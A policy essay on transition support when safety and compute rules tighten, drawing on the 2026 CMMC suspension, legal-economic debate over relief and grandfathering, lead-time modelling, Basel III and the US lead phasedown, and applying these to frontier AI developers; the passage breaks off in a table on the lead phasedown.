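# Transition Support When AI Safety or Compute Requirements Tighten

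## What transition support is and how to tell who needs it

Transition support is any help, in the form of time, exemptions, money or supplies, that regulated firms receive to meet a stricter requirement. Governments provide most of it, and the need for it usually becomes clear when a deadline is close and many firms are not ready.

A US defence rule reached that point in 2026. Since 2017, contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information have had to follow a federal list of security requirements, and for about eight years the Department of Defense largely took their word that they did. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to end that. From 10 November 2026, many of these contractors would have had to pass an independent assessment to compete for contracts. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026)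 put the number of firms needing one at about 80,000. In December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment bodies and 633 certified assessors, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. The department suspended the assessment requirement on 13 July 2026. In September, it ordered its contracting officers to remove outside assessments from contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. The security requirements stayed in force, and firms continued to assess themselves.

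### The four forms and who pays for them

The suspension was support in the form of time, and the department had already tried or considered the other forms. In *Transition Policy*, the legal economist Kaplow (2003) describes a range of options for any legal change: compensating the losers, exempting investments that predate the rule, delaying the rule, applying it only in part, and applying it immediately in full. Safety rules need one more option, which is to supply what firms need to comply.

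Giving firms more time means a later deadline for everyone, a phase-in, or an extension for a single firm. It costs the treasury almost nothing, but the people whom the rule protects carry the old risk for longer. Under CMMC, that meant the armed forces, whose weapons data sits on contractors' networks. Firms that complied early also lose out, because they bought a certificate that their rivals no longer need. And some firms stop work when a deadline moves. Redspin, which carries out CMMC assessments, surveyed contractors in the summer of 2026. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that 21.9% had delayed certification or significantly slowed their efforts, while 78.2% were pressing on or already had their certificate. The true share that slowed down may well be higher, because firms that answer an assessor's survey probably care more about certification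 than most.

An exemption removes the requirement for particular firms, products or contracts, temporarily or permanently. The burden again falls on the people the rule protects, and also on competitors who must still comply. CMMC had a version of this from January 2025, when the department let senior acquisition officials waive the assessment for individual contracts.

Financial support includes grants, loans and cost shares, and taxpayers usually fund it. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon have grant schemes that list CMMC compliance as an eligible cost. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposed ten-year federal loans that firms would repay through their contract rates. The defence budget would then pay much of the cost through higher prices.

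Supply means providing equipment, trained assessors, written guidance or a shared facility that a firm cannot readily buy. The provider bears the cost, and most supply is slow because someone has to build things or train people first. Guidance is the exception, because one document can serve any number of readers. Project Spectrum, the Pentagon's free advice and training service for small contractors, had 21,535 registered users in July 2025. A pilot that gave small firms a ready-made secure cloud to work in had 75.

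### Finding out why firms cannot comply

Choosing among these forms of support requires knowing what makes compliance difficult, and people disagreed about that in the case of CMMC. When the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced the suspension, its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs". Auditors, vendors and the contractors themselves pointed to other obstacles, each of which calls for a different remedy.

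The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment, with roughly $31,000 going to the assessor and the rest to the firm's own preparation and paperwork. The Pentagon left out the cost of fixing a deficient network, reasoning that contractors should have fixed theirs years ago. The US Small Business Administration included more costs and estimated about $594,000. A five-person company told Congress that it had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessor and repairs together. These figures cover different things, and CSIS noted that some critics of the programme conflate them. A grant sized to the assessor's fee would cover only a small part of what an unprepared firm has to pay.

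The time a firm that is ready today has to wait for an assessment is a more useful measure of a shortage than the number of assessors. Certificates last three years, so 80,000 firms would need around 27,000 assessments a year, or some 290 for each of the 92 bodies. That suggests a shortage, and GAO found that the department had not worked out what it would do if private assessors could not meet the demand. But *CMMC Bottleneck*, a page from ISI Defense, reported that 8% of existing assessor capacity was in use, and below 10% on average since the programme began, because so few contractors were ready to be assessed. ISI sells compliance help, so it has an interest in telling firms that they are unready. Both accounts can be true, because assessors can be idle while most firms are unprepared and then face a queue when everyone applies together. *CMMC Is Not Cancelled*, from the security consultancy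 TrustedSec, described contractors trying to get audited all at once before the deadline.

A firm that must split its network, encrypt its data and move sensitive work into a separate system needs time to rebuild. But many contractors had already had most of a decade. When the department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022, all ten were violating the standards. At least some of them probably could have complied within five years and didn't because nobody was checking. A diagnosis has to distinguish firms that cannot comply from firms that have not bothered to, because the second group needs inspection more than help.

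The last obstacle was confusion about what the rule covered. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reported on a November 2026 hearing where small contractors said that agencies mark sensitive information inconsistently. As a result, they said, a firm may secure an entire package of data, and every system that handles it, when only a small part needs protection. Large contractors had meanwhile been pushing the stricter certification level onto suppliers whose work did not require it, in case it later did. Lyndon Lattie, who runs the five-person company with the $200,000 quote, testified that the department's own reform task force had also concluded that clearer marking had the greatest potential to reduce the number of firms facing these costs.

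If Lattie's account is right, it also suggests that regulators should first clarify which firms the rules cover. When instructions are unclear, firms that wrongly believe they are covered look for money, time and an assessor, which worsens every other shortage. Clarifying the scope may make the remaining problems much smaller.

General research on compliance gives similar advice. Weaver (2015), in *Getting People to Behave*, argued that policy makers should consider all the barriers to compliance, match their instruments to the most important ones, and allow for differences within the group. In practice, that means splitting a rule into its separate requirements, listing the firms that will miss the deadline for each, and asking every firm on the list a few direct questions.

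| Reason the firm cannot comply | Question that brings it out | Support that answers it | What the wrong support does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little money | Could the firm comply by the date if someone else paid? | Grant, loan or cost share | Extra time alone: the firm reaches the new date with the same bill |
| Too little time to rebuild | Does the work outlast the lead time even with full funding? | Later date or phase-in, with milestones | A grant: the firm pays more for rushed work and is still late |
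| No equipment or assessor to be had | How long does a ready, funded firm wait? | More assessors, equipment or shared facilities | A subsidy: fees rise and the queue grows |
| No agreed instructions | Would two assessors give the same answer on what counts? | Written guidance and a quick way to get rulings | A grant: public money pays for protection that nobody required |

The subsidy in the third row is the easiest mistake to make, because firms stuck in a queue and firms short of cash both report that they cannot get certified. If assessors can handle 1,000 firms a year, and 3,000 firms want a certificate but only half can afford one, a grant that lets all 3,000 pay still produces 1,000 certificates. The queue gets longer, fees go up, and part of the grant ends up with the assessors. Higher fees should draw in new assessors eventually, but CMMC limited entry by requiring an assessment body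 to pass a government assessment of its own before it could start, and 14 candidates were still waiting for theirs in December 2025. Grants to contractors would not have sped up those assessments. This argument is based on how queues work, and CMMC stopped too soon to test it.

The department did plan for one mismatch that GAO examined. Officials said they would use waivers if outside factors, such as a lack of assessors, caused serious trouble. GAO objected that waivers would not fix the underlying shortage, and that frequent use would defeat the programme's purpose of verifying compliance. Waivers would also not have helped everyone who was stuck, because the department's memo ruled them out for work that only contractors with a security clearance could perform. Subcontractors to those firms would still have needed certificates, however long they had to wait.

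Many firms have more than one problem and run into the second after solving the first. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer in Georgia, told the same hearing that her specialist suppliers, such as heat-treatment shops, need full engineering drawings, and that blacking out the sensitive parts would also remove the manufacturing details. Better marking would help such a shop less than it would help an office-based firm. A shared secure system for viewing drawings would help it more, though Giddens pointed out that some printed copies would still have to go to the shop floor.

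Firms benefit from claiming they can't comply, and vendors benefit from claiming that firms aren't ready, so a regulator does better to ask for documents than for opinions. Useful documents include written quotes, records of order dates and the assessor's waiting list. *Regulatory Theory*, an academic handbook, includes 14 questions about why people do or do not comply, covering both their motives and their capacities. Officials can ask firms these questions before a new obligation takes effect, when the answers are most useful.

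### The AI terms

The same diagnosis works for artificial intelligence, but it requires a few terms. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. During training, a computer program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, using a vast body of text and other data, until the model performs well. These numbers, called the model weights, are stored in files. Anyone who copies the files can run the model without paying to train it, which is why security rules focus on them. Deployment means putting the finished model to use, whether by selling access to the public or by running it inside the company.

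Compute is the processing power that training and running a model use up. Engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one elementary sum or multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the training compute of a language model at six operations for every weight and every token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, takes about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. A threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP would not cover this model, but it would cover one with twice as many weights trained on the same data. A developer can use this calculation to tell before training starts whether the duty will apply.

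In an outside evaluation, an assessor independent of the developer tests a model, for instance to see whether it can help someone build a weapon or whether its safeguards hold up under attack. These assessors have a role similar to that of the 92 bodies under CMMC, and a shortage of them would cause similar problems.

Stricter AI rules come in two kinds that call for different help. A safety requirement governs what a developer must test, secure or report. Many safety requirements use a compute threshold to decide whom they cover, such as a law that makes every developer above $10^{25}$ FLOP test its models. A safety requirement gives a developer extra work, and any of the four reasons in the table may hold it back. A compute requirement governs who may hold, use or rent processing power, and on what terms. An example is a law that forbids a company to rent more than a set number of chips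 without a licence. A company under a compute requirement may lose access to processing power its business depends on, and a grant to buy chips won't help if it isn't allowed to have them. Compute requirements also affect firms that train no models, such as chip sellers and data centre owners.

AI rules now tighten through statutes, voluntary accords (such as the White House Accord of 2026) and export controls. The European Union has postponed the requirements for high-risk uses in its statute, the AI Act, but some support for firms is already in place. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the Commission runs a Service Desk that gives information on the Act, and a voluntary AI Pact that invites companies to take on the Act's key obligations. Both mainly help firms that are unsure what the law requires, so a developer that knows what to do but cannot find an evaluator would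 need a different kind of support.

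## Whether to give relief at all

Knowing why a firm cannot comply helps a regulator choose a form of support, but it doesn't settle whether the firm should get any. Lawyers and economists have debated whether to give support since the 1970s, usually under the name "transition relief". Much of the debate concerns grandfathering, or exempting plants, products or models that existed before a rule took effect.

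### Legal change as a business risk

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that uncertainty about government action is in many respects like any other uncertainty a business faces. A firm can lose money because a rival invents something better, customers go elsewhere, or a legislature tightens a rule. Governments rarely compensate firms for new rivals or lost customers, and Kaplow saw little reason to treat a tighter rule differently.

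In the 2003 paper, Kaplow used floods to explain how relief affects incentives. People who build on a flood plain and bear their own losses will build less where floods are more likely. If the government pays for the damage, owners keep the profits of the dry years and pass the losses to taxpayers, so they build too much. A firm that expects relief when safety rules tighten has the same reason to build a cheap plant and take the risk. Bailing out owners after a flood can't change what they have already built, but it affects what people build later because they learn from what a government does. If a government promises no relief and then always gives in, firms will plan on getting relief.

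The argument depends on whether the new rule is good. Relief that weakens a bad rule does some good, and Kaplow notes that the ideal delay for a harmful reform would be infinite. Firms that ask for more time sometimes object to the rule itself, and a regulator who thinks they are right should change the rule.

Who carries the risk also matters. Kaplow treats large companies with many shareholders as roughly indifferent to risk, because each shareholder owns a little of many things. Smaller firms could buy insurance, and premiums that rise with the size of the investment would keep them careful about how much they invest. But hardly anyone sells this insurance. Masur and Nash (2010), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief*, attribute this mainly to the difficulty of pricing it. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, attributes it to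 correlated losses, since one new rule can hit a whole group of policyholders at once. He concludes that new standards should generally be somewhat milder than would otherwise be efficient. The lack of insurance hurts small firms most, because they can absorb few regulatory losses on their own.

### Old plants and new plants

The best-known reply to Kaplow is that a rule that is right for new plants can be wrong for old ones. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, gives the example of a factory that installed an approved smoke scrubber five years ago. A cheaper and better scrubber is now available, and anyone building a factory today should have to use it. To comply, the old factory would have to buy the new scrubber, remove the old one and perhaps rebuild around it, while the public would gain only the difference in performance.

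Shavell also considers a firm whose device leaves a 7% risk of a $700,000 accident. A $20,000 replacement would cut the risk to 5%, reducing expected losses by only $14,000, so the firm should keep what it has. If the accident would cost $900,000 and a $22,000 device would cut the risk to 4%, expected losses would fall by $27,000 and the firm should switch. But if removal and repairs add $8,000, the switch costs $30,000, which again favours an exemption. If the firm is about to close the plant for renovation anyway, and this extra work would then cost only $1,000, it should upgrade during the renovation.

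An exemption that makes sense today may therefore not make sense in ten years. Shavell criticises the US Clean Air Act for letting old power plants stay exempt indefinitely while they grew more expensive to maintain and pollution controls improved. He would have preferred a time limit, or a requirement to show that each exemption still made sense.

His argument covers only precautions that last. A firm that inspects its tanks for leaks pays for each inspection as it happens, so last year's inspections are no reason to excuse it from a stricter schedule this year. Staff training and reporting systems fall in between, because part of their value carries over. Huber (2011), in *Transition Policy in Environmental Law*, describes a statute that draws roughly this distinction. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 phased in the double-hull requirement for existing tankers but raised liability for spills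 at once.

The case for an exemption is also weaker where no earlier rule applied. If a factory has no scrubber, the public gets the whole benefit of a new one, and only the extra cost of fitting it into an existing building can justify exempting the factory.

Shavell argues that exemptions do not make firms less careful about the future, because a firm under a regulatory standard installs the scrubber the regulator specifies, and a good regulator has already allowed for possible future changes. This holds in his model, but only for choices that the earlier standard determined. Where there was no standard, or a loose one, the firm chose its own design, and its expectations about relief could affect that choice. Firms working with a new technology are often in that position.

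### A worked example

Kaplow and Shavell can both be right about the same plant. Suppose a firm is designing a plant, and a safety system would cost 10 to build in now or 40 to add later. There is a 50% chance that a suspected hazard turns out to be real. If it does, a plant without the system will cause harm of 25, and the government will require the system. If it doesn't, there will be no harm and no rule.

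Building the system in from the start is worthwhile because it costs 10 and prevents expected harm of 0.5 × 25 = 12.5. A firm that expects no relief will build it in, since leaving it out means a 50% chance of paying 40 to retrofit, an expected cost of 20. A firm that expects an exemption will leave it out, which is Kaplow's worry. But if nobody foresaw the rule and the plant is already built, Shavell would point out that forcing a retrofit costs 40 to prevent harm of 25, a waste of 15.

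| What the firm expects | Builds the system in? | If the hazard is real | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible rule, no relief | Yes | The plant already complies | 10 |
| Possible rule, with an exemption | No | Harm of 25 | 12.5 |
| No rule | No | Forced retrofit at 40 | 20 |
| No rule | No | Exemption, and harm of 25 | 12.5 |

A firm that gambled on an exemption and a firm that never saw the rule coming end up with identical plants. Retrofitting either plant wastes 15, so when the time comes, an exemption looks sensible for both. Firms can predict this, so the threat of a forced retrofit makes them prepare only if they believe the government would go through with it at a loss.

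Requiring one wasteful retrofit can still be worthwhile if it persuades more than six later firms to build the system in from the start, because each firm that prepares saves society 2.5 on average (12.5 less 10).

A strict policy of no relief also makes firms prepare too much when the chance of a rule is between 25% and 40%. A firm that faces a bill of 40 will build the system in whenever it thinks the chance of a rule is above 25% (10 ÷ 40), but the system is worth its cost to society only when the chance is above 40% (10 ÷ 25).

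A charge of 25 on any plant that lacks the system when the hazard proves real would avoid both problems. The firm would then build in the system only if the chance of the hazard being real exceeded 40%, and a firm without it would pay the charge instead of wasting money on a retrofit. Shavell argues more generally that when firms pay for the harm they cause, through a pollution tax or strict liability (which applies whether or not they were at fault), they take their own past investments into account and nobody has to design exemptions. But this works only if someone can measure the harm and the firm can pay for it, and neither is likely for a rare catastrophe.

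Where a charge won't work, temporary grandfathering is a compromise between the two sides. Masur and Nash quote an earlier article by Nash and the legal scholar Richard Revesz, who accept it where equipment is long-lived and controls cost far less to build in than to add later. Nash and Revesz would also limit relief to firms that invested in advanced controls before the law required them. This helps with the problem of identical plants, because a firm that gambled has no early investment to show.

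Regulators should set the standard for new plants and the exemption for old ones together, because the exemption affects how strict the standard should be. Suppose ten exempt old plants each cause harm of 25. A strict standard would cut the harm from a new plant to zero, but would make new plants so expensive that only two owners would replace theirs, leaving total harm at 200. If a milder standard allowed harm of 5 per new plant, eight owners would replace theirs and total harm would fall to 90. A regulator who picked the ideal standard for new plants before considering exemptions would end up with the worse result.

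### Who decides, and the lobbying that follows

Exempt firms have lower costs than new competitors, so they have good reason to spend money on keeping the exemption. Masur and Nash write that relief won by lobbying can lead to more lobbying to extend it. Relief may only postpone a fight with an industry until the exemption is about to expire, though people sometimes defend it as a way to avoid that fight.

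Masur and Nash argue that in many cases the legislature should decide whether to give any relief, because that decision involves questions of fairness and legitimacy. An independent agency should then choose the form of relief and who receives it. A firm that successfully lobbied the legislature for relief would still not know whether it would benefit. The Pentagon's cybersecurity programme, CMMC, had no such separation, because the Pentagon itself wrote the rule, granted waivers and suspended the assessments.

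Such a division could also help with credibility. Kaplow mentions that a legislature can impose a transition policy on an agency in advance, and warns that deciding case by case invites costly lobbying. A firm that wants an exemption has little reason to lobby an official who can't grant one. Still, an agency that deals with one industry for years can come to adopt that industry's views, so the division probably reduces the pressure without removing it.

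### Fairness, politics and essential supply

Other arguments for relief have less to do with efficiency. The most common is that changing the rules is unfair to a firm that followed them when it built. Huber objects that, taken to its extreme, this argument would allow no change in the law at all, and that nobody can say where reliance begins. If a firm that built a factory deserves protection, it is hard to see why a firm that had only drawn up the plans doesn't. Kaplow adds that the argument is circular, because firms can reasonably count on relief only where governments normally give it.

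American courts have rarely sided with owners who claim that a regulation takes their property and that the government must compensate them. In one sample of such claims that Huber cites, owners won 9.8%. Serkin and Vandenbergh (2018), who studied the problem for natural gas plants, cite an 1887 case in which the Supreme Court rejected a brewery owner's argument that Kansas had taken his property by banning alcohol. Today's test depends partly on whether the owner's expectations were reasonable, and Serkin and Vandenbergh argue that expectations can become less reasonable as the evidence of harm grows. In *Prospective Grandfathering* they propose that governments announce a rule well before adopting it and let utilities recover their costs faster in the meantime. Anyone who invests after the announcement would find it hard to argue that they had not expected the rule. They also warn that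 the outcome of any particular case is hard to predict.

Some fairness claims are sound. A firm that upgraded voluntarily, only for its new equipment to fall just short of the rule, has a good claim to keep using that equipment for some years. So does a small firm that could not have foreseen the change. A firm that delayed upgrading to see whether the rule would pass can't make either argument.

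A more practical reason to give relief is political. If the affected firms can block the ideal law, the choice is between no law and a law with exemptions, and the exemptions are worth accepting if the resulting law is better than the status quo. Masur and Nash credit this argument to the legal scholar Saul Levmore. At an event that Harvey covered for the trade publication ExchangeMonitor, Revesz described exemptions for existing polluters as a way to win their support or at least weaken their opposition.

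Firms have reason to exaggerate their power to block a law, so a government should test the claim before granting relief. In 1980 the US Congress passed the Superfund law without relief for incumbents, even though it made companies pay to clean up hazardous waste where dumping had been legal at the time. Huber notes, however, that the law set off an enormous amount of litigation. A government should also check that a law with relief is better than no law. It may not be, because protected old plants can keep running when cleaner ones would otherwise have replaced them, although studies disagree about how much this raised pollution.

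The argument from essential supply is different because it concerns people outside the industry. Huber imagines a rule requiring every car on the road to meet the standards for new models by the following January. Most drivers would have no legal car, and manufacturers could not replace all the banned cars in time. Kaplow's reasoning has less force here because the drivers had no say in the design of their cars.

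A regulator can test such a claim by asking what exactly would stop, who else could supply it, and how long that would take. If other suppliers could step in within three months, three months of relief is enough. The relief should also protect the service rather than the company. Unconditional relief would confirm a company's belief that the public can't do without it, which leaves it little reason to prepare for tighter requirements.

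### Three questions for a policymaker

**Was the change foreseeable?** This depends on what a competent firm would have expected when it chose its design. The best guide is dated evidence, such as published drafts, similar rules in other countries, and the firm's own warnings to investors. In the worked example, a firm that had reason to put the chance of a rule above 40% should have built the system in, so it has a weak claim to relief.

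If a retrofit costs much more than building the system in from the start, the timing of the rule matters, but the gap doesn't justify an exemption by itself. The regulator also has to compare the retrofit's cost with the harm it would prevent over the plant's remaining life. Suppose the retrofit costs 40 and building the system in would have cost 10. The retrofit is still well worth it if it prevents harm of 100, but not if it prevents only 25.

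**Can the firm bear the cost?** Firms close all the time, and a closure matters to the public mainly when it interrupts something essential or leaves too little competition. But a firm's means also affect how it prepares. A firm worth only 15 can lose no more than 15, so its expected loss from a forced retrofit is 7.5 instead of 20, and it won't spend 10 to avoid that. Refusing relief does little to make such a firm prepare, but help before the deadline might persuade it to.

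A firm that foresaw the rule and can pay to comply should normally get no relief, even if its retrofit is somewhat wasteful, because other firms will learn from how the government treats it. If the firm could not have foreseen the rule and the retrofit costs more than the harm it prevents, an exemption until the next major overhaul makes sense. If the firm foresaw the rule but can't pay, money or supplies before the deadline are better than an exemption after it.

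Several large frontier developers have publicly called for regulation, so they can hardly say that stricter safety rules surprised them. They might fairly say that they couldn't predict a particular requirement, such as a specific data centre design. Much of the work that safety rules require, such as testing and incident reporting, recurs with every model, and on Shavell's reasoning, past effort of that kind doesn't justify an exemption. Some retrofits could be very expensive, such as rebuilding a working data centre to protect model weights from theft or retraining a finished model to remove a dangerous ability. These may justify extra time for the building or model concerned, if the risk in the meantime is tolerable. The case for public money is weak, because companies of this size can usually raise the funds and their shareholders can spread the risk. Expecting leniency would also do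 real damage, because these companies are now designing the systems that future rules will cover.

Small developers have a better claim. A company of ten people may have nobody who follows draft legislation, and a lower compute threshold could unexpectedly bring it under a new duty. It can't buy insurance against that, and a single retrofit might use up its cash. But the danger to the public depends on what a model can do, whatever the size of its developer, and a company with little to lose has less reason to prepare. If a small developer has a dangerous model, it is therefore better to make compliance cheaper before the deadline than to waive the requirement. A high compute threshold already leaves out most small developers. The few that cross it have probably built something powerful, so an exemption for them would be hard to defend.

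## How long to allow and how steeply to tighten

A regulator that decides to give firms time must also decide how much, and whether to introduce the requirement in one step or several. More time makes compliance cheaper but leaves people exposed to the harm for longer. Economists have developed most of the theory for pollution, where a regulator can set either a quantity (how much firms may emit) or a price (what they pay for each tonne), and the two need different schedules.

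### Why quantities and prices need different schedules

Williams (2010), in *Setting the Initial Time-Profile of Climate Policy*, asked when a rule should start gently simply because it is new. His model has a firm that makes its product with polluting equipment:

$$Y = F(H, E)$$

Here $Y$ is output, $H$ is the stock of equipment and $E$ is emissions. A firm with more furnaces gains more from each tonne it is allowed to emit. A firm can cut $E$ overnight by running its furnaces less, but changing $H$ takes time because old equipment wears out at a fixed rate and faster replacement costs more per unit.

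A firm that pays a price for each tonne it emits will keep emitting until the last tonne earns just enough to cover that price. The regulator wants it to stop when the last tonne earns just enough to cover the harm it causes. The price should therefore equal the harm done by the last tonne, however slowly equipment adjusts.

If every tonne of emissions does the same harm, the price on emissions should go to its full level on the first day and stay there. Emissions fall at once because firms run their furnaces less. Each furnace now earns less, so firms also buy fewer new ones, and emissions keep falling for years as the old ones wear out. A regulator that limits the quantity of emissions instead should tighten the limit along the same path, and this is the main economic argument for a phase-in.

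If each extra tonne does more harm than the one before, the price should start above its long-run level and then fall, because emissions are highest at the start. In the extreme case, where harm is very low up to some threshold and very high beyond it, emissions should be cut to the threshold immediately, with no phase-in. Firms with old equipment can stay under such a limit only by producing less, and their output recovers as they replace that equipment.

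Regulators can also use Williams's result to check a phased standard. If the cost of the last unit of reduction rises with each step, the early steps were probably too lenient, because firms skipped cheap reductions and later had to make expensive ones. Williams noticed this pattern in the US trading programme for sulphur dioxide and in the EU's carbon market, where tighter second phases implied higher prices. He calls his model highly stylised and doesn't rule out other justifications for the two programmes' schedules.

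One possible justification for tightening over time is that the danger itself is growing. For pollutants that accumulate, Williams assumed that the amount in the environment was steady before the rule began. Holland (2012), in *Comment on "Setting the Initial Time-Profile of Climate Policy"*, objected that carbon dioxide is still building up and that climate policy will only slow the buildup. Each year's emissions then do more harm than the previous year's, which pushes the best carbon price up over time, while the slow replacement of equipment pushes it down. Holland concluded that we can't tell from theory alone whether a carbon tax should start low.

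Williams discusses two other grounds for a gradual start. One is to spare the owners of existing equipment. Suppose existing furnaces can't be resold or run more cleanly, and a tax is high enough to stop anyone building another but too low to shut them down. Announcing the tax a few years ahead would stop new building just as well as imposing it today, and the owners would pay less. In less extreme cases, delay sacrifices some emissions reductions. Charging the full price immediately and compensating owners directly, for example with free permits, would then be cheaper. A gradual price makes sense only if the government can't compensate owners directly.

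The other reason to stagger coverage is limited enforcement capacity. An agency that can monitor only a few firms might start with the largest polluters and add the rest as its capacity grows, much as the sulphur dioxide programme did. Williams thinks it might be better to cover everyone immediately and concentrate inspections on the largest. That works when firms can comply with a rule before they are inspected. It would not have helped with CMMC, where the requirement was to pass an assessment.

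### A simple rule for lead time

Williams's model gives the shape of a schedule but not its length in months. A simple formula, invented here for illustration, shows what the length depends on. Let $T$ be the lead time in months. Rushing costs firms $a/T$ in total, so halving the lead time doubles that cost. During the lead time, the public suffers harm of $h$ a month.

$$\text{Total cost} = \frac{a}{T} + hT$$

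The total is lowest where one more month would save firms exactly as much as it costs the public, which means $a/T^2 = h$, or:

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{a}{h}}$$

If $a$ is 3,600 (in millions of dollars times months) and $h$ is $100 million a month, the best lead time is six months.

| Situation | Lead time (months) | Cost of rushing ($ million) | Harm while waiting ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
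| Best choice | 6 | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Deadline too early | 3 | 1,200 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Deadline too late | 12 | 300 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Best choice if harm is $400 million a month | 3 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Best choice if supply support halves $a$ | about 4.2 | about 425 | about 425 | about 850 |

Because of the square root, the best lead time changes proportionally less than the estimates behind it. If the harm is four times as high, the lead time only halves. Firms that exaggerate their rush costs fourfold would get twelve months instead of six, so they still have good reason to exaggerate.

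The last row shows that supply support lowers the total by roughly $350 million, so it is worth buying for anything less than that. About $300 million of the saving comes from cheaper compliance, even if the deadline stays at six months. The other $50 million comes from an earlier deadline, so a regulator that pays for the support but doesn't change the date will lose that part.

The biggest omission is uncertainty about $h$. If harm is equally likely to be $100 million or $400 million a month, the regulator should use the average, $250 million, which gives a best lead time of 3.8 months. A small chance of much greater harm matters more. With a 99% chance of $100 million a month and a 1% chance of $40 billion, the average is $499 million and the best lead time falls to about 2.7 months. For many new technologies, nobody can say whether that chance is 1% or 0.01%, and the formula is then useful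 mainly for showing how much the lead time depends on the guess.

The formula also assumes that enough money can speed up any work without limit, but some work has a minimum duration, such as training an assessor or waiting for concrete to set. The formula treats all firms as identical and assumes that they start work on the day of the announcement, but firms may wait if earlier deadlines have slipped. Some may use the time to buy more of the old equipment before the deadline, which adds to the harm.

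Waiting can bring benefits that the formula ignores. Goulder (2020), in *Timing Is Everything*, notes that delay gives people time to find cheaper methods, though he expects this to offset only part of the cost of delay for climate change. An early standard can also steer buyers towards the wrong product. Armitage (2022), in *Technology Adoption and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, studied support for halogen and compact fluorescent bulbs. That support saved energy immediately but may have kept some households from buying the more efficient LEDs that came later. An intermediate step is therefore most useful when the equipment it requires will also count towards the final standard. If firms would have to replace that equipment for the second step, a single later deadline may be cheaper.

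Goulder argues mainly for speed. Economists usually compare policies as if they would all start on the same day. A less efficient policy that can start soon may be better than a more efficient one that is delayed in a legislature, because it avoids some of the harm of waiting.

### What a longer phase-in saved in banking

The formula assumes that rush costs fall steeply as lead time grows, and bank regulation offers some evidence on whether they do. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, central bankers and supervisors from the major economies agreed on the Basel III rules, which required banks to fund more of their business with capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Banks would need capital equal to 7% of their assets, weighted by risk, and large banks had about 5.7% at the end of 2009. National regulators were to phase in the new minimum from January 2013 to January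 2019.

Banks that need more capital may lend less or charge more for loans, which slows the economy. The Macroeconomic Assessment Group's *Assessing the macroeconomic impact of the transition to stronger capital and liquidity* (2010) combined dozens of economic models from central banks and other institutions to estimate this effect. With an eight-year transition, the median estimate was that GDP would fall at most 0.22% below its forecast path, after nearly nine years, and then begin to recover. The largest fall was 0.25% with a four-year transition and 0.29% with a two-year one. The reduction in annual growth differed more, at 0.03 percentage points for the eight-year transition and 0.11 for the two-year one, because the loss occurs over less time in a short transition.

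A transition four times as fast therefore deepened the worst loss by only about a third. If the whole loss had come from speed, as in the formula, it would have quadrupled. The three estimates fit a curve of roughly $0.20 + 0.19/T$, with $T$ in years. Three points are too few to establish a curve, but this one suggests that most of the loss came from holding more capital, regardless of the deadline, and that even a two-year deadline added less than 0.1% of GDP. When someone cites a large compliance cost to argue for a later deadline, the regulator should ask how much of that cost would disappear with more time.

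The estimates are uncertain. For each percentage point of capital added over eight years, the middle three-fifths of the models' estimates ranged from a loss of 0.07% of GDP to 0.30%, and some were above 0.5%. The group also thought that a long transition would help banks in ways that most of the models left out, such as giving markets time to absorb new shares. According to Investment Executive's *Tougher bank rules would produce benefits*, the Bank of Canada estimated an initial loss of roughly 0.3% for each point of capital with a four-year transition and 0.5% with a two-year one. All these figures count only the costs of the transition, so finding the best length would also require an estimate of the crises that stronger banks would avoid in the meantime.

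Many banks did not use all the time they had. *How have banks adjusted to higher capital requirements?* (2013), an article from the Bank for International Settlements, examined 82 large banks and found that they raised their capital ratios between 2009 and 2012, before the phase-in began. Most of the increase came from profits they kept instead of paying out. On average the banks kept expanding their lending, but *Banks and capital requirements* (Cohen and Scatigna, 2016), a study of 101 banks, found that lending by European banks shrank.

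The Macroeconomic Assessment Group had expected that banks might move early to prove their strength to the markets, especially if competitors were doing so. Banks also like to hold more capital than required, and Juselius, Marques and Tarashev note that they have done so under several sets of rules. It is hard to tell how much of the early increase was due to Basel III, because investors who had just lived through a crisis probably wanted safer banks anyway. But a published final target seems to encourage firms to move early when outsiders can see how close each one is to meeting it. In that case, a long phase-in mostly helps the weakest firms, and a regulator could consider giving extra time only to them.

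### How the United States took lead out of petrol

Regulators can also let firms arrange much of the timing among themselves, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did in the 1980s. Refiners had added lead to petrol since the 1920s because it was the cheapest way to stop fuel from igniting too early in the engine. Lead damages children's brains and raises adults' blood pressure. It also ruins catalytic converters, so most new cars from the 1975 model year needed unleaded petrol, and leaded petrol would eventually have disappeared as old cars were scrapped. The EPA's regulations were meant to speed this up.

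EPA scheduled its first limits on refineries for 1975, then postponed them until 1979. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) describes what followed.

| From | Limit (grams of lead per gallon) | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5, averaged over leaded and unleaded petrol | 0.8 to 2.65 for small refineries; 0.8 for one year for others that made enough extra unleaded |
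| November 1982 | 1.1 in leaded petrol | Trading between refineries; looser limits for very small ones until July 1983 |
| January 1985 | 1.1 in leaded petrol | Trading, and banking of early reductions |
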